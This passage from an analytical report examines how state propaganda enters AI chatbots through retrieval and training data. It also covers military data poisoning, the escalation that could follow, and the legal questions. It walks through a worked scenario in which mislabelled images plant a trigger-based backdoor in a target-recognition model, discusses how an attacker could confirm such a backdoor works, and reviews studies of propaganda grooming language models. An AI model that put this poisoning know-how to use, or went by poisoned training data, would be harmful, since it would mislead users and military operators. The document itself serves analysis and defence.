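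The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of subjects. But a propagandist would expect to do best where nobody else has written anything, so grooming and data voids can work together. Pravda may dominate the results about a laboratory in Armenia because journalists have ignored the laboratory, and may have published the story for that reason. The researchers accept that someone can create a data void artificially. To separate the explanations, they would need to compare equally obscure subjects that the network covered heavily with ones it hardly covered.

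Later audits also suggest that how often chatbots repeat propaganda depends heavily on the subject. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a research organisation, chose subjects in data voids, where little reliable information is available. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. These rates are high partly because of how GDI chose the questions. By contrast, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that when the German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots, they cited the Pravda network in response to only two.

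The user's language matters too. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise as the election approached, so the paper mainly attributes these citations to the way the assistants retrieve pages. A search in Russian turns up more Russian sites, and an answer that cites a state outlet isn't necessarily false. Still, the study was much larger than the 2025 audits, and its comparison between languages doesn't depend on a handful of false stories.

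Chatbots can also weaken existing restrictions on propaganda. The European Union blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but most chatbots still give users access to the outlets' content, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* uses such findings to estimate that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. Its researchers started with the share of people in each country who use chatbots for news, then used search data to estimate how much of that news concerns Ukraine. They multiplied the result by the number of answers per visit and the share of answers that Russian sources influence. An error in any of these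 figures carries through to the total. The share of influenced answers is especially uncertain because the audits produced rates from 5% to about 70%, depending on the questions.

### How quickly retrieved material can act

Most of these audits tested chatbots that can search the web, so they reveal little about training. Retrieval can change a chatbot's answers quickly. The China Media Project reports that a popular chatbot was recommending the Apollo-9, the fake smartwatch from the Chinese television demonstration, within hours, which is too soon for a developer to have trained and released a new model.

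The watch was also a data void, since no genuine page mentioned it. A false claim about a well-known product would have had to compete with real reviews. Even so, the method is cheap. Chinese shopping sites sell three-month subscriptions to such services for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), and one provider claimed more than 200 clients in a year.

Timing can help show whether a chatbot picked up a falsehood in training or through retrieval. A model's training data stops at a cutoff date, so a chatbot that repeats a falsehood invented after that date must have found it through retrieval or in the user's question. If the chatbot can't search the web and repeats an older falsehood that the user didn't mention, training is the more likely source, though the model could also have made it up by chance. The difference matters because blocking a website stops chatbots from retrieving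 its pages but doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

### Russian propaganda in Common Crawl

In an April 2026 audit of Common Crawl, DFRLab found that the archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the archive, since each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion pages. DFRLab expects these articles to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and cites the 250-document experiment. But Pravda's articles about Ukraine compete with a great deal of other text, unlike the trigger in that experiment.

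DFRLab tested whether propaganda had entered a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by giving it the opening of an article and letting it continue. It used the version without chatbot training, which only predicts the next words. If the model reproduces the rest of a distinctive article, it was almost certainly trained on that text.

| Material | Copies in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
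|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages from the site | No |
| News articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites | Empty pages | No |
| A press release on Glassbridge sites about a Chinese state documentary | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

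Common Crawl didn't capture the text of the Glassbridge articles because the sites load it with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript. The press releases on the same sites load normally.

The test could not show whether the Pravda network had succeeded, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The result for the RT article is good evidence that its text was in the training data, perhaps through copies on other websites. It doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would present the story as true, because a model can complete a famous lie word for word and still label it false when asked about it.

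A model's failure to reproduce text is weaker evidence, because models memorise only a small part of what they train on, mostly passages that appear many times. DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that pages can be in Common Crawl without reaching a model. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, but the model may instead have learned from them without memorising the wording.

Propaganda can also reach training data through websites that developers trust. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the Pravda network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. About half were in Russian, 580 in Ukrainian and 133 in English. A developer who collects one of these Wikipedia pages also collects the claim that the link supports, though not the text of the linked article. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that about 900 other websites had linked to Pravda articles in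 a year. In a sample of English-language sites, just over 80% of the citations treated the articles as credible.

### Chinese state media in training data

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight and colleagues, provides the most thorough evidence about training. It presents six studies, only some of which can show cause and effect.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Kind of evidence |
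|---|---|---|
| 1 | State-coordinated articles with the text of a public training dataset | Descriptive |
| 2 | How often commercial models complete state phrases and ordinary phrases | Descriptive |
| 3 | Copies of one model after further training on different Chinese texts | Causal, but in a small open model |
| 4 | Answers to the same questions in Chinese and English | Causal for the effect of language, but not for the effect of state media |
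| 5 | The same comparison with questions from real users | Causal for the effect of language, but not for the effect of state media |
| 6 | Answers about 37 countries with different levels of press freedom | Correlational |

For the first study, the researchers gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset built from Common Crawl, for documents that shared five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

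A matching page usually shares some passages with a state article rather than reprinting it. Human checkers judged that at least 85.6% of the pairs that only just counted as matches involved copying. Waight and colleagues report that matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. This comparison overstates the state's reach, because it counts copies of state text anywhere but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of both, the ratio fell to a still large 12 to one.

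Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models could complete phrases from state-coordinated media. It gave them the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of such media, each 20 words long. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic closely matched the remaining words for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models had therefore probably seen the state's wording in training, but that alone doesn't mean it changed their answers to other questions.

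### The training experiment

The third study tested whether such text can change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues started with Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and further trained copies of it, each on one of three collections. The first contained scripted news, the second unscripted Chinese news on similar subjects from the same years, and the third a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then used the same English examples to train every copy to answer questions.

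When questioned in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two collections also made the model's answers more favourable, but by less. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages had called it autocratic.

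The copies differed only in their training text, so that text must have caused the difference. The comparison with unscripted news shows that the government's script had an effect beyond the choice of subject. The comparison probably understates the overall effect of state control, because the state also controls the newspapers that printed the unscripted articles.

The figure of 6,400 articles is a poor guide to how many it would take to shift a commercial model. Llama 2's training data had little other Chinese text to offset the articles, whereas CulturaX alone has 189 million Chinese documents. The model was also trained on the articles last, and text used late in training tends to affect a model more. The researchers used LoRA instead of training all the model's parameters. They repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, but say they can't know how closely their method resembles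 commercial training.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### Commercial models in different languages

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each came from. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

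The researchers then used AI models as judges to compare more chatbots. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose Chinese answers were always very slightly more favourable would score 100%.

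The fifth study repeated the test with 822 questions that people had typed into ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The pattern held, so the researchers' wording didn't cause it.

These experiments show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. People who write in Chinese may simply be more favourable to China than people who write in English, even when no one scripts what they write, and a company's safety training may work differently in the two languages. Waight and colleagues rely on their other studies to argue that state media is the more likely explanation. The training experiment supports this most strongly, because it shows that training a model on scripted text makes its answers more favourable to China, mainly when they are in Chinese.

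The sixth study covered 37 countries, selected because each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. It put 4,941 questions about these countries to models in both English and the official language. For countries with less press freedom, models gave more favourable answers in the local language than in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were similar or slightly more critical.

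This is a correlation across 37 countries, which also differ in wealth, population and how much their citizens write online. The researchers tested whether models are simply more polite in the languages of unfree countries by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear, which rules out that explanation. The result also held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

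Most of the models in these audits date from 2024 or earlier. On a companion website, the researchers use newer models to repeat the memorisation test and the comparisons between languages.

There is strong evidence that Chinese state media has affected commercial models, though nobody knows how large the effect is. A state's direct control over a developer may influence answers more than its media does. In a separate test, China's DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions. Centrum.cz reports that Alice, a model from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian.

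### What access to training data would settle

Researchers with access to a company's final dataset could see how much propaganda survived its filters. DFRLab could see which Pravda pages Common Crawl had archived, but not which ones a developer had kept. With the dataset, DFRLab could count the Pravda articles on each subject and compare them with honest reporting on it.

The company could then switch off web search and ask its model about claims that only Pravda sites had published before the cutoff date. It would also need to ask about equally plausible claims that nobody had published, because a chatbot may agree with a false suggestion it has never seen. If the model endorsed Pravda's claims much more often than the invented ones, the Pravda network would have changed the model through training. Outsiders could run the same test on any recent open model, though without the dataset they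 could not be sure where a claim had come from.

Measuring the effect of Chinese state media would require training two models, one on the full dataset and one on a copy in which every document that matched state-coordinated media had been replaced with different Chinese text on the same subjects. Suppose the first model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 84% of the time and the second did so 60% of the time. Since 50% would mean no difference between the languages, state text would account for most of the gap. If the second model still scored 80%, the cause would mainly be other Chinese writing or later training. Researchers could do this now with a public dataset and a smaller model, but the result would not reflect a company's own filters and fine-tuning.

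Researchers can't use training data to measure how often people see propaganda that a chatbot retrieves. They would need anonymous records of what users ask and which pages the chatbot consults. With those records, they could count these cases instead of relying on the American Sunlight Project's chain of estimates.

Even complete access to the training data wouldn't let researchers measure all of the state's influence, because the data doesn't include articles that censors deleted or that journalists were afraid to write. Researchers could add deleted articles preserved in archives and see how the model's answers change, but they can't do this for articles that were never written.

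## Whether poisoning would work in a war

Even if a state plants a backdoor in an enemy's AI and it survives later training and inspection, commanders still need a reason to rely on it instead of jamming, decoys, forged signals or camouflage, which armies already know well. A working backdoor could hide things that camouflage can't. But the attacker has to plant it long before the war and can rarely check that it works.

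### Poisoning compared with other methods

Kunertova lists poisoning training data as one of several ways to attack military AI, along with blinding or deceiving sensors, cutting data links and damaging hardware. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, while a forged signal imitates a real one. The ratings below are based on how each method works, not on trials.

| Method | Access needed | Lead time | Reliability | Useful after discovery? | Can the attacker confirm that it worked? |
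|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A transmitter within range | Hours | High against radio links, none against cables | Yes, until the enemy changes its equipment | Often, because drones lose contact |
| Decoys | Ground that the enemy watches | Days | Lower if the enemy compares several sensors | Yes, with changes | Yes, if the enemy fires at them |
| Forged signals | Knowledge of what real units transmit | Days to months | Lower if the enemy compares several sensors | Partly | Sometimes, if the enemy reacts |
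| Evasion | Control of the attacker's own vehicles | Days to months | Varies with angle, distance and light | Until the enemy retrains its model | Partly, on captured or similar systems |
| Poisoning | A route into the training data | Months to years | Unknown before use | Rarely | Seldom before a battle |

Poisoning is attractive mainly because it can create a weakness where none exists. In the vehicle program, an evasion attack such as turning the gun to the rear hides the 9-metre tank but not the 11-metre one, which still measures 10 metres. A backdoor triggered by a white stripe would hide a tank of any length.

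*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis for the US Marine Corps, argues that armies must learn to deceive machines because machines feel no fear and suppressing fire won't stop them. Strom tried both evasion and poisoning on simple programs with simulated data. A test like this can compare the strength of the two attacks, but it leaves out the years an attacker would have to wait and the uncertainty about which data the enemy will use.

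That uncertainty matters a great deal to a commander. Suppose a general has to move 100 vehicles across open ground and expects to lose 30 with ordinary camouflage. With only a backdoor for protection, the general would lose 5 vehicles if it worked and 60 if it failed. The backdoor would be the better choice only if it had more than about a 55% chance of working. At 17%, the figure from the earlier example with five uncertain steps, the general would lose about 51 vehicles on average.

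The general would do better to use both the backdoor and camouflage nets, perhaps by weaving the trigger into the nets. If the backdoor failed, the nets would still limit losses to 30, so average losses would fall to about 26. This supports Conti's view that poisoning works best alongside camouflage and decoys.

The attacker could test the backdoor by driving marked vehicles past the enemy's drones. If the drones normally attack half the vehicles they see, there is about a 3% chance that five marked vehicles would all escape attack by luck, so if all five did, that would be fairly good evidence that the backdoor works. But the test would risk five crews, and an alert enemy might notice which vehicles its drones kept ignoring.

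### Deception of military AI in Ukraine

In Ukraine, armies already use camouflage that often defeats automatic targeting, without tampering with its training data. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His figure is an estimate, not a measured result. Russian troops also have to hide from human drone operators, so fooling the software may take no extra effort.

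Poisoning adds less where camouflage works this well. If drones already miss 55 of every 100 vehicles, even a perfect backdoor could save only the other 45. Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting effective against large offensives, in which vehicles are not camouflaged. A backdoor would be most valuable in those conditions, or for ships and fixed sites that are hard to conceal.

Bad training data has made at least one military model unreliable, though no enemy was involved. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, despite a confidence score of 90%, according to Military Times. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed "the wrong training data". A saboteur would want this kind of failure, but trials in realistic conditions exposed it while the system was still experimental. Those trials would probably not have detected a backdoor.

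### From a corrupted picture to a commander's screen

Suppose a saboteur adds several hundred pictures of missile launchers to a public collection of aerial images. Each launcher has the same patterned canvas cover, and each picture is labelled "lorry". A contractor uses the collection to fine-tune an army's target-recognition model. When war breaks out, the saboteur's side covers its launchers with the same canvas.

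| Stage | What goes wrong | What could stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The contractor accepts the false labels | A second labeller, or records of who supplied the pictures |
| Training | The model learns to associate the canvas with lorries | Correctly labelled pictures of launchers under the same canvas |
| Testing | The model passes | Test pictures from another source that show the canvas |
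| Use | The model classes a covered launcher as a lorry | Radar, infrared or intercepted signals |
| Display | The launcher is missing from the commander's list of targets | A person who looks at the original picture |

Developers often set aside part of a collection for testing. Here, some of those test pictures would show covered launchers labelled "lorry", so the model would score higher if it repeated the false label. The army could avoid this by photographing its own vehicles for the test, but it would have no particular reason to cover them with that canvas.

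Other sensors offer better protection because the saboteur would have to defeat each one separately. A radar might detect the launcher's shape through the canvas. The display would need to show the officer any conflict between the radar and camera results, since software that defaulted to the camera's result would hide the warning.

A person is much better at catching a false alarm than a missed target. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff (2026) points out that if a model identifies a tank, an operator can check the sensor data. But nobody has a reason to look when the model labels a vehicle a lorry. Suppose drones photograph 10,000 vehicles a day and the model marks 50 as launchers. At ten seconds each, an analyst could check those 50 in about eight minutes, but the other 9,950 would take almost 28 hours. If three launchers were hidden among them, a random check of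 2% would have only about a 6% chance of including at least one.

Poisoning is more promising for hiding weapons than for provoking attacks on the wrong target. According to Military Times, every Ukrainian drone company it interviewed leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. An operator could stop a drone that mistook an ambulance for a launcher, but would not be alerted to a launcher that the drone failed to recognize.

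### A system that mixes secret and open sources

Decision-support systems give an adversary more ways to attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes one that combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite pictures of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians. It ranks possible targets and gives a confidence level and sources for each. When an analyst picks one and asks how to strike it, the system suggests aircraft and weapons and estimates the harm to civilians. If the target starts to move, the analyst can ask for new options that use only the forces already nearby.

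An attacker could poison the underlying model's training data, place decoys for the satellite to photograph, or write false posts. False posts would usually suit the attacker better than poisoning, because the attacker could write them the same morning and change the story if the enemy did not react.

Secret sources don't necessarily correct a false public one. Suppose analysts see a 10% chance that a warehouse holds missiles, and a local post reporting missiles there is twice as likely to appear if they are there. One such post should raise the chance to about 18%, and five independent posts would raise it to about 78%. If one forger wrote all five, a system that counted them separately would greatly overestimate the chance. Analysts could then mistake an intercepted call between two officials who had read the same posts for confirmation from a secret source.

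According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, adding commercial and open data to military intelligence systems makes them more useful but also gives an enemy more data to corrupt.

Unlike forged posts, poisoning could make the model leave a certain unit out of every summary. An attacker might be able to do this through the public web, because commercial language models now operate alongside targeting software. The main American system, Palantir's Maven, uses radar, imagery and communications to build a shared picture of the battlefield and suggest courses of action, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven reportedly includes Anthropic's Claude, though the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Claude does not directly create targets.

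Such an omission would be hard to catch. Pfaff notes that analysts can rarely compare a language model's assessment of an enemy's intentions with the truth, because they have incomplete information. There may also be fewer analysts. Pfaff cites an American army corps whose AI-assisted fire support team of 20 did work that had taken significantly more people during the Iraq War.

### The Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded

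In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported in September that the warning was wrong and that an analyst had used AI to produce the report (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources, and later accounts don't independently confirm it because they draw on the same story.

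Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the most detailed account of the events. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

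The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* differs on one point, saying the analyst supplied both the secret and the public material. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

Reformatting the chatbot's answer probably made the error more dangerous. The guess then looked like any other intelligence report, and commanders treated it as accurate. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching them in targeting.

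There are no reports that an adversary corrupted the data. The sources described the error as a hallucination, a false statement that a model makes up. To cause this incident, an enemy would have had to make the chatbot give one particular wrong answer about one ship at the time an analyst asked. The case shows that a false answer can get far within a military organisation, but it is little evidence of whether a saboteur could choose that answer. Officials caught the error by comparing the claim with the intelligence behind it, and the same check would have caught a poisoned answer.

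### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

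The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite pictures showed walls between the school and the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

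Officers are supposed to check older target records against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that some staff had relied on Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public account depends on what officials have told the press.

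American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, which made checking harder. But the school was a fixed site that had been visible for years, so it could have been checked before the war. If checking a target against recent pictures took half an hour, checking 1,000 would have taken 500 hours, about three months' work for one person. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

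No report suggests that an adversary altered the targeting data or poisoned a model. The known fault was an outdated record, which even a model trained on perfect data could have passed on. Minab shows how dangerous a false record can be when people expect software to catch it. Someone with access to the database could exploit that reliance by planting a false record, but that would be tampering with a system's inputs rather than poisoning its training data.

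Kunertova warns that the complexity of military AI makes foreign interference hard to tell from system failure, so accidental errors like these could help a saboteur. But frequent errors also give commanders a reason to check the software's output, which could expose a planted fault. Palantir has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target, according to Zee News.

### Exercises and incidents that would settle the question

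The SABER programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, tests how well battlefield AI withstands attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the military to test decision-support systems on simulated "military ranges", mainly to find out how the systems might depart from what their operators intend. Either kind of test could show whether poisoning adds anything to older methods.

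Organisers of a military exercise could give two attacking teams the same budget. One team would use only jamming, decoys, forged signals and camouflage. The other could also try to corrupt the defenders' training data a year in advance, without knowing which datasets the defenders would use. The defenders would filter, test and retrain as usual. Before each mock battle, the poisoning team would have to predict in writing whether its backdoor would work, because commanders can't plan around an unpredictable weapon.

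If camouflage alone hid half the vehicles and a backdoor raised that to 70%, each team would need about 90 vehicle sightings for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisers would also need to repeat the attack on several separately trained models, since testing only one model would show only whether a single attempt had succeeded.

Another exercise could measure how well officers catch a system's errors at wartime speed. The system would sometimes report a false target and sometimes miss a real one. If the officers caught most of the false targets but few of the omissions, armies would know to spend more effort looking for targets their models miss.

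Investigators would have convincing evidence of poisoning in a war if they found that a model overlooked vehicles with a certain marking, that the enemy had painted this marking on its vehicles before an attack, and that the training data contained mislabelled pictures of it. The blind spot alone would not be enough, because models can develop one by accident. Armies would have to preserve their training data for investigators to check this. If investigators examined the models and data from a long war between two armies that relied heavily on AI and found no planted faults, that would be good evidence that both sides had found easier ways to deceive each other.

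## Escalation, attribution and law

In a crisis, a government might have only hours to decide whether a system was failing because of an ordinary fault or because an enemy had corrupted its model, a question that investigators could spend months on after a war. A wrong answer could start a war that neither side wanted. Lawyers also disagree about how far international law restrains a state that corrupts another state's model, mainly because the corruption would usually happen in peacetime.

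### Doubt about warning systems and forces

RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of military command and control, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by using force. Corrupted data could undermine that stability by making a state see a threat that does not exist. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) gives the example of surveillance systems that feed information to nuclear commanders. If an adversary compromised these systems, leaders might believe that an attack was imminent. A backdoor that hid a real threat would be less likely to start a war, because the targeted state would not react to a threat it had not detected.

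Doubt about a defence system can be dangerous even when the system works. Suppose a country's air defences would stop 80% of incoming missiles, and its rival has 100. If the country waits for an attack, 20 missiles will get through. If it strikes first and destroys 60 of them on the ground, only 8 will, so striking first prevents 12 hits. Suppose the country's leaders then hear of a possible backdoor in the defences and think there is an even chance that they would stop only 20%. The leaders would expect an average of 50 hits if they waited and 20 if they struck first. The doubt has raised the benefit of a first strike from 12 hits to 30.

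RAND's command study similarly warns that a state may be tempted to strike first if it doubts that its command systems and ability to retaliate would survive an attack. But the effect depends on which system the state doubts. Leaders who distrust the models that choose their targets have less reason to expect a first strike to succeed, so this doubt could restrain them.

Leaders may have little time to work out whether a model has been poisoned. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that military AI may shorten the time for decisions even when it is not part of a nuclear weapon system, and that opaque recommendations can bias leaders towards acting. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* adds that shorter warning times leave fewer opportunities to verify a threat. An operator can check one radar against another in minutes, but searching a model's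 training data takes much longer.

### Telling a fault from an attack

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence: Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* (2026), written for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, uses five scenarios to explore attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure. It finds that states may struggle to tell deliberate interference from an ordinary malfunction, which could lead to miscalculation and mistrust. The spread of attack techniques to non-state groups makes the culprit harder to identify.

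Suppose that one in 20 serious faults in an army's AI comes from sabotage, and that a warning model fails just as a rival mobilises its troops. If that timing is ten times as likely with a planted fault as with an accidental one, the chance of sabotage rises from 5% to about 34%, so an accident is still more likely. But a president who has just lost a warning system may find it hard to believe that the failure was an accident.

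RAND also finds that Britain's defence becomes less credible to adversaries and allies if they merely believe that British AI is vulnerable. An ally that suspected a fault in British targeting software, for example, might plan to fight without British support. RAND suggests more tentatively that attacks on AI may favour offence over defence.

The most dangerous scenario involves systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state might corrupt a model that sorts satellite pictures for a rival's army, without knowing that the rival's nuclear commanders also rely on it. Those commanders could reasonably suspect that the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike.

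Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop, but not how likely it is. RAND recommends that governments set clear red lines, maintain fallback systems and keep channels open to their adversaries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. A government could then explain that a software fault had sent its drone across a border. But it might be reluctant to hand over training records as proof, because a rival could learn from them how to attack the system.

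### What drives escalation

Participants in the workshop Kunertova describes were less worried about AI itself. They considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by massed AI-enabled drones and ranked seven possible responses by how likely each was to escalate the conflict.

| Response | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy and electronic warfare | First choices, often used together |
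| Conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and laser or microwave weapons | Second-line responses |
| Economic sanctions | Useful in the medium term, but not as an immediate response |
| A nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics | The least likely and most escalatory response, and unacceptable over NATO territory |

They concluded that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties matter more than whether an attacker uses AI. They also thought that enemy troops near a border would seem more threatening than an AI-powered swarm. Kunertova cites earlier research that found attacks on large drones are less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft.

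By this logic, a state whose army found a backdoor during testing would probably protest or retaliate quietly, while a backdoor that made an air-defence battery shoot down an airliner could lead to war.

The workshop's conclusion is compatible with RAND's concern about ambiguity, because the workshop considered a visible attack carried out with AI rather than secret sabotage of another country's AI. Participants also thought that AI's speed and opacity could increase the risk of accidental escalation, and that complex systems make it easier for an attacker to deny involvement.

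A war game could test the two ideas together. Every team would face the same failed warning system and the same number of deaths. The organisers would tell some teams that the cause was a fault, others that it was sabotage, and the rest that nobody knew. If the uncertain teams responded as forcefully as those told it was sabotage, uncertainty about the cause would itself be a danger.

### Whether a hidden fault can deter

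Unlike a missile, which still works after a government displays it, a backdoor can become useless once revealed, because the rival can retrain the model or switch it off. The government that holds the backdoor also may not know whether it works. Sulmeyer, in *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack*, observes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of cyber operations with confidence, which helps explain why such operations have rarely had broad, lasting strategic effects.

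A state with several backdoors in a rival's models could reveal one to prove that it can plant them. The rival would then have reason to fear that there were more, but also to search every model built from the same data. Vague hints would give away less, but they would be less convincing because a state with no backdoors could make them too.

Bluffing might still have some effect. RAND (2020) points out that deterrence depends partly on the AI capabilities states believe their rivals have, whether or not they exist. A government that half-believed a rival's hints might hesitate to start a war using AI it no longer trusted. But if it doubted its air defences, as in the missile example, it might be more inclined to strike first.

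Ambiguity can also help the defender. Kunertova recommends that NATO show that it can withstand attacks while hiding the details of its sensitive AI systems. That secrecy would give a saboteur less reason to expect success. Kunertova adds that NATO must still be able to hold its own people accountable for what these systems do.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a much more ambitious form of deterrence, "mutually-assured AI malfunction". In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) explains their argument that if one great power were close to developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a rival might be tempted to launch a disarming strike first. In their view, only a carefully calibrated threat of malfunction can avoid this instability. Lonergan presents the proposal as an example of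 hype about military AI and contrasts it with more cautious work by Edward Geist.

Poisoned training data would be a weak basis for a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. The threat would work only if the rival expected its project to fail, but the saboteur could not be sure that it had corrupted the right dataset or that the damage would survive later training. A backdoor that stayed hidden would not stop the project, because the developers would believe they had succeeded. Cutting off a data centre's electricity would be easier to confirm, though more openly hostile.

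### Sabotage in peacetime

In the Lieber Institute article, Conti finds the legal authority for covert poisoning in Title 50 of the United States Code, which allows the president to approve covert action. Conti argues that the Pentagon's intelligence staff could provide technical help while another agency led the operation, citing the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as precedent. The Pentagon manual that Conti relies on does not define specific cyber techniques, so the claim that it covers poisoning is an interpretation.

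Presidential approval would not settle whether the operation was lawful under international law. Corn and Jensen argue in Articles of War that data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force, which the United Nations Charter generally forbids. The victim would then probably have no right to respond with force, because a state may use force in self-defence only against an actual or imminent armed attack.

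A second rule forbids states from coercing each other on matters that each is entitled to decide for itself. For Corn and Jensen, the intended result matters more than the corruption of the data. Making a rival's drones slightly less accurate might not be coercive. Corrupting the data behind its pension system, then offering to repair the damage in return for a change in trade policy, would come much closer. But the rival could argue that sabotaging its drones deprived it of the right to choose its own defences, and there is little state practice to settle the question.

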